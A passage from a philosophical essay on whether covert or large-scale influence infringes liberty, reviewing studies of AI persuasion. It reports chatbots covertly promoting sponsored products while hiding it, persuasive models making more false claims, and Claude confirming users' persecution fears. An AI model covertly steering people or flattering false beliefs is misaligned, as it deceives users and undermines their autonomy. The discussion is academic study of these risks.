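Some of the effect of intention may be unrelated to manipulation. In most of the experiments where the tourist's role affected the businessman's rating, the businessman's intentions also lowered the tourist's rating, though the businessman had no influence on the tourist. Only bypassing had a clearly stronger effect in one direction than in the other. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded more than 120 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or using a repeated internet address.

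Other results are mixed. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz (2013) found people excuse someone less when a brain tumour changed him than when another agent did. Gunnar Björnsson later found that an infection that slowly made a man more selfish reduced his perceived responsibility about as much as deliberate manipulation did. If Björnsson's finding holds up, being changed by an agent may not reduce blame any more than being changed by circumstance does.

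*The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* proposes another explanation and tests it experimentally. Plum is the only person in his universe who has been manipulated, and the paper suggests that we judge him less free partly because he was singled out. If that is right, people might object less to an A that steered everybody than to one that steered only B, though it would be odd to conclude that steering everybody made people freer.

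These experiments can show which features of manipulation people notice, and they give some support to distinguishing influences by the means used. But they measure judgements about responsibility, usually for a killing, and B's decision to take up plumbing raises no question of blame. Murray and Lombrozo also mention evidence that the mere possibility of manipulation doesn't reduce perceived responsibility. A republican can accept that finding and still hold that A's unused power makes B unfree, since it could do so while leaving her fully responsible for everything she does.

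### What A would have done if B had been different

Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by how reliably each person's intentions bring about the outcome. In an example they borrow from the psychologist William James, Romeo will find a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas a card will stop iron filings from reaching a magnet. The more an outcome depends on a manipulator who, like Romeo, would find a way round obstacles, the less it depends on the person being manipulated.

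The two stories about B therefore differ in structure. If she had hated mending the pipe, she would have gone back to her blog in the story with the burst main, but in the other story A would have tried something else. The example of B's contrary sister showed the same pattern on a small scale, because a steering A would have treated her differently.

To measure it, imagine that B had been less inclined towards plumbing, and compare two ways in which A might then have behaved:

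adjustment = P(plumber | A responds to the difference) − P(plumber | A acts as before)

Suppose this less willing B would have a 0.1 chance of becoming a plumber after mending the pipe. A predicts this and finds her a well-paid job instead, which raises her chance to 0.85, an adjustment of 0.75. The adjustment for the burst main is 0, because it can't respond to what B is like.

In the two-box case, nearly everyone would take the $500,000, so the outcome hardly depends on B's temperament, even though A would not adjust to it. If B had taken a vow of poverty, she would have left the $500,000 alone, and an A that was simply making an offer would have let her. The adjustment is 0, so the measure separates the two original cases as most people would. This result depends on our assumption that A would accept her refusal. If A would have secretly talked her out of her vow, the adjustment would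 be high, even though the B who wanted the money would have seen the same two boxes.

The difference matters to B because, unlike circumstances, an agent can adapt to her precautions. If she notices that wet Mondays make her gloomy, she can put off big decisions until Tuesday. But if A wants her to be a plumber, A can wait until Tuesday too, so knowing herself better no longer protects her. This is probably the best reason to treat A's plan differently from a burst water main that led her to the same career.

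Markets are a harder test because they adjust without anyone planning it. If fewer people want to be plumbers, plumbers' wages rise until enough people choose the trade. But this adjustment isn't aimed at B in particular. If she still refuses, someone else takes the job, so wages change little in response to her refusal. A strict upbringing is closer to A's conduct, since parents who want their child to become a plumber may well try one method after another. People sometimes call that a loss of freedom, at least once the child has grown up.

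Diana's case differs again, because if this zygote hadn't suited her plan, she would have assembled another, and someone other than Ernie might have been born. She overrode nobody's inclinations, because Ernie didn't exist yet, and she left him alone afterwards. That may be why a life planned from the start seems less like control. Sripada believes such cases don't make the person seem unfree. The God of Molinism could be like A, if he would have rearranged the world until B chose plumbing. He could also have picked a world for its overall merits and accepted whatever B chose in it. Middle knowledge is compatible with both, so it doesn't by itself make him a manipulator.

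Adjustment alone doesn't make anyone unfree, though. A good teacher tries one explanation after another until each pupil understands why seven eights are fifty-six. The result hardly depends on the pupil's temperament, but the teacher works openly, gives reasons, and would stop if the answer were wrong. So we still need to ask what means A would use when it adjusts.

B can have a complaint even if A doesn't adjust to her reactions. Suppose A secretly broke her pipe once, and would have given up if she had called a plumber. Her reaction would then have decided the outcome, as it did with the burst main, so it's hard to say that A controlled her choice of career. She could still object that A had broken into her kitchen.

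## Whether the strength and scale of influence matter

When A breaks B's pipe, it makes a large difference to one person. A is harder to judge when it makes a small difference to a great many people. Suppose one billion people ask A about careers, and each has a 50% chance of choosing plumbing over blogging. A wants more plumbers, so it mentions plumbing first, and everyone's chance rises to 52%. To B, who is one of the billion, two percentage points hardly seem worth complaining about, but about 520 million people become plumbers instead of 500 million. If the new order puts nobody off plumbing, about 20 million choices differ, all in A's direction.

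Either A can redirect the working lives of 20 million people without making anyone less free, or someone lost liberty and we have to say who.

### Looking for a threshold

Strength alone can't determine whether influence infringes liberty. In the two-box case, A raises B's chance of going home $500,000 richer from roughly zero to roughly one, and B has no complaint. A threshold of strength above which influence infringes liberty could therefore apply only to influence that is objectionable for some other reason, such as secret steering.

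Even then, the limit is difficult to set. If it is five percentage points for each act, A can move the advert to shift B's chance by two points, delay the bus to shift it by two more, and carry on until the total reaches fifty. The limit would have to apply to the combined effect of everything A does that affects one choice.

Percentage points are also a poor measure of strength. If A's influence puts nobody off, the share of plumbers who would have done something else without it is

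(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

where *p*₀ is the chance of choosing plumbing without A's influence and *p*₁ is the chance with it. A rise from 50% to 52% gives 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. A rise from 1% to 3% is also two points, but it gives 0.02/0.03, or two-thirds. If the choice were whether to join a cult, a two-point push could account for most of the members.

An average can also hide how strongly A affects particular people. A two-point rise may mean that everyone became slightly more inclined towards plumbing, or that A's wording decided the matter for one person in every 50 and made no difference to the rest. If the latter, 20 million people are in much the same position as B in the career case, and a threshold for average influence would excuse A because they are averaged with 980 million others. We don't reason that way about pollution. If a factory's smoke gives 20 people in a city cancer,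 the factory has harmed people, even if no doctor can say which 20 patients would otherwise have stayed well.

So secret steering probably affects liberty however weak it is. B has a much weaker complaint about being steered by two points than by fifty, and a regulator might sensibly ignore one person's two-point complaint, but that doesn't mean it should ignore a billion of them.

### When everyone moves the same way

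A small push on each person can give A nearly complete control over the total. If a billion people choose independently, each with a 50% chance of plumbing, the number of plumbers typically varies by only about

√(1,000,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15,800

A's 20 million is more than 1,200 times that. If the billion people were voting, a push of one hundredth of a percentage point would move 100,000 votes and decide a tied election almost every time.

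Real voters don't choose independently, because the same news reaches all of them. If shared events typically move the result by three points either way, a two-point push raises the chance that A's side wins from 50% to about 75%. An influence that no voter could notice can therefore have a large effect on who wins, though it doesn't give A complete control.

Suppose a thousand advisers, each with a million users, replace A. Each adviser pushes its users by two points, and on average half the advisers favour blogging. B's odds shift by as much as before, and about 20 million choices still differ. But most of the pushes cancel out, so the number of plumbers typically changes by about 630,000 instead of 20 million. If liberty depends only on how each person's odds change, the two worlds are equally bad. Anyone who thinks the world with one A is worse must be objecting to something collective.

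The nature of the collective objection depends on the choice. Too many plumbers may mean low wages for plumbers, which is a harm but not obviously a loss of liberty. In an election, though, people are trying to decide something together, and if A decides it for them, even those who would have voted the same way anyway have lost their share of control. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, argue along similar lines that the moral concerns about campaigns by the political targeting firm Cambridge Analytica and Russia's Internet Research Agency can't be reduced to the effects on individuals. Benn and Lazar, in *What’s Wrong with Automated Influence*, likewise think the objection to manipulation has more force against a whole system of influence than against one party's dealings with another, and that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

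Someone could reply that only individuals have liberty, and that the voters have lost democracy instead. That is partly a dispute about words. A republican would say that B's share of control over her government is part of her own freedom, so she can lose liberty when A swings an election, even if A didn't change her vote.

### Experiments on persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far existing AI systems can move people's opinions. They had 19 large language models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers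 estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with claims that could be checked. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, but the share fell as models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to argue from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product, since telling another model to make up information led to more of them without making it more persuasive.

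A later series of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic. (The AI's leads come from more than one experiment, so the two columns don't add up to quite the same total.)

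| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

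These figures measure agreement with a policy rather than a choice, so they can't directly replace the two points in the plumbing example. Another of the 2026 experiments came closer to measuring choice by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured choices directly. One in five products was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time. They did so 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page and 40.7% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored products and hide that it was doing so. If the chatbot deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored product, the earlier formula implies that about 45% of those who chose one with the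 chatbot would have chosen an unsponsored product with the search page.

None of this measures liberty, because a good lecture also changes people's minds, and on most accounts someone who learns something true from it is at least as free as before. To find out whether participants lost any liberty, we would need to know which of them responded to true claims, whether they could have checked the false ones, and who had power over them. On an account based on open options, it also matters that anyone could still disagree, keep the pound or buy the other product.

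### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers worked at Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone really values, they mostly had a Claude model rate each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the person in these ways.

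The rater found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for instance where Claude confirmed someone's fears of persecution. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. In 0.048% of all conversations, the rater saw signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% it saw signs that they had acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

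Averaged over all of Claude's users, these effects would look negligible, but for someone who ends a relationship over an imaginary conspiracy, the effect is enormous. The affected users often asked for what they got. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe. People who had adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations well, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

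The study would have missed the career case. If A chose when to speak, told B only true things, and led her into a job that suited her values, her beliefs would be accurate and her actions authentic. Sharma and colleagues would therefore count no disempowerment, even though A had directed her career. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude was pushing many users in the same direction.

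In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots instead of users. They had a language model produce 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, sent the requests to 25 models, and had another model mark the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. The other four behaviours were correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries.

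The test for value manipulation might simulate a user who cares more about palindromes than money, and a model lost marks for steering the user back towards money. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on this test, at 25%. They may have been giving advice most people would call sensible, which shows how hard it is to score support for agency without taking sides.

When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, their average scores agreed moderately well with the marking model's (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but individuals agreed less well with one another (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. It can't measure liberty either, because its users are imaginary. At most, it shows whether a model behaves in ways that might help real people make their own choices.

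### Reasons to expect less influence

The effects of persuasion fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new £1 bonus showed no detectable effect on giving. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, the result suggests that a single conversation is unlikely to change a population's opinions for long.

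A fading effect can still have lasting results if someone acts before it fades. It can change a vote if it lasts until election day. If B signs a three-year contract the morning after talking to A, she may still be bound by it after her enthusiasm for plumbing has worn off by spring.

The experiments also paid people to sit through the arguments. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people may choose to discuss tax policy with a machine for that long without being paid. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) therefore calls for field experiments, in its case with people who post abusive comments online.

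*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots shifted the attitudes of its 336 participants, but that people with more extreme views sometimes resisted. The claim about resistance came from reading the conversations, so it is more a hypothesis than a result. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so initial disagreement alone offers little protection against influence.

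Warnings may help more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, on 60 policy positions chosen because AI had argued for them effectively before. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't have the same effect. That makes sense, since B learns more from knowing that a salesman wants a sale than from knowing his profession.

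*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* resists the argument that people have little or no control over the influence of targeted advertising, using evidence about how well such advertising works. But even weak influence can be harmful. *Measuring Automated Influence* points out that people can feel some morally relevant effects of targeting whether or not it works. For example, B might stop looking up plumbing courses because she dislikes being watched, even if no advert has ever changed her mind.

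Competition is the best reason for optimism about collective liberty. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If many groups can build persuasive systems, their influence may largely cancel out, as it did with the thousand advisers, provided the systems are independent. If one company's model ran inside all thousand advisers, that company could choose which positions they argue for, and they would then behave much like a single A. Competition also doesn't help the 20 million people whose choices still differ.

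### How far existing systems are from A

A can predict how B in particular will respond, but the persuasion experiments measure average effects on groups, and a system can have a large average effect without predicting who will respond. In 2025 tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models personal information, such as participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points.

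They also built a system that resembles A more closely. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the system compared at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for two open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. A would do the same with far better predictions, and it could act on buses and pipes as well as words.

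The conversations in the 2026 experiments ended in May of that year, and more capable systems may narrow the gap. Better evidence on three matters would help show whether people should worry about their own liberty, their collective liberty, or neither.

Researchers could have a system forecast what each participant would choose after each of two messages, seal the forecasts, and then pick a message for each person at random. Each person receives only one message, so researchers can't completely check a forecast of how that person's choice would differ between the two. But they can compare groups. Suppose the choice of message changes the share of people who pick an option by two percentage points. If the forecasts are useless, the people forecast to respond will shift by about two points, like everyone else. If the forecasts are perfect, the system will have identified the one person in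 50 whose choice depends on the message. Perfect forecasts would favour the view that individuals lose liberty, because a system that could identify these people could steer them almost at will.

**Persistence.** If effects fade and repeated conversations don't build on one another, the case for a practical threshold gets stronger. But they might build up. Suppose one conversation moves B 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, which is about what the 2025 experiments found for GPT-4o. If she has a similar conversation every month and the effects simply add up, her total shift just after each one approaches

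10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

and never falls below about 6.7 before the next. Many people talk to chatbots far more than once a month, though repeated arguments may well lose their force.

If people who use one system make increasingly similar choices, while people who use different systems don't, the worry about its collective influence becomes more serious. Similar choices aren't enough to show a loss of liberty, since a system that told everyone the truth about smoking would also make their choices more alike. A company could run a better test by giving a random half of its users a model with a different slant. If their choices of career or party followed the slant, the company could shift how many people chose each option without any individual user being able to detect it. If they didn't, other influences on people would probably be strong enough to keep one system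 from deciding for everybody.
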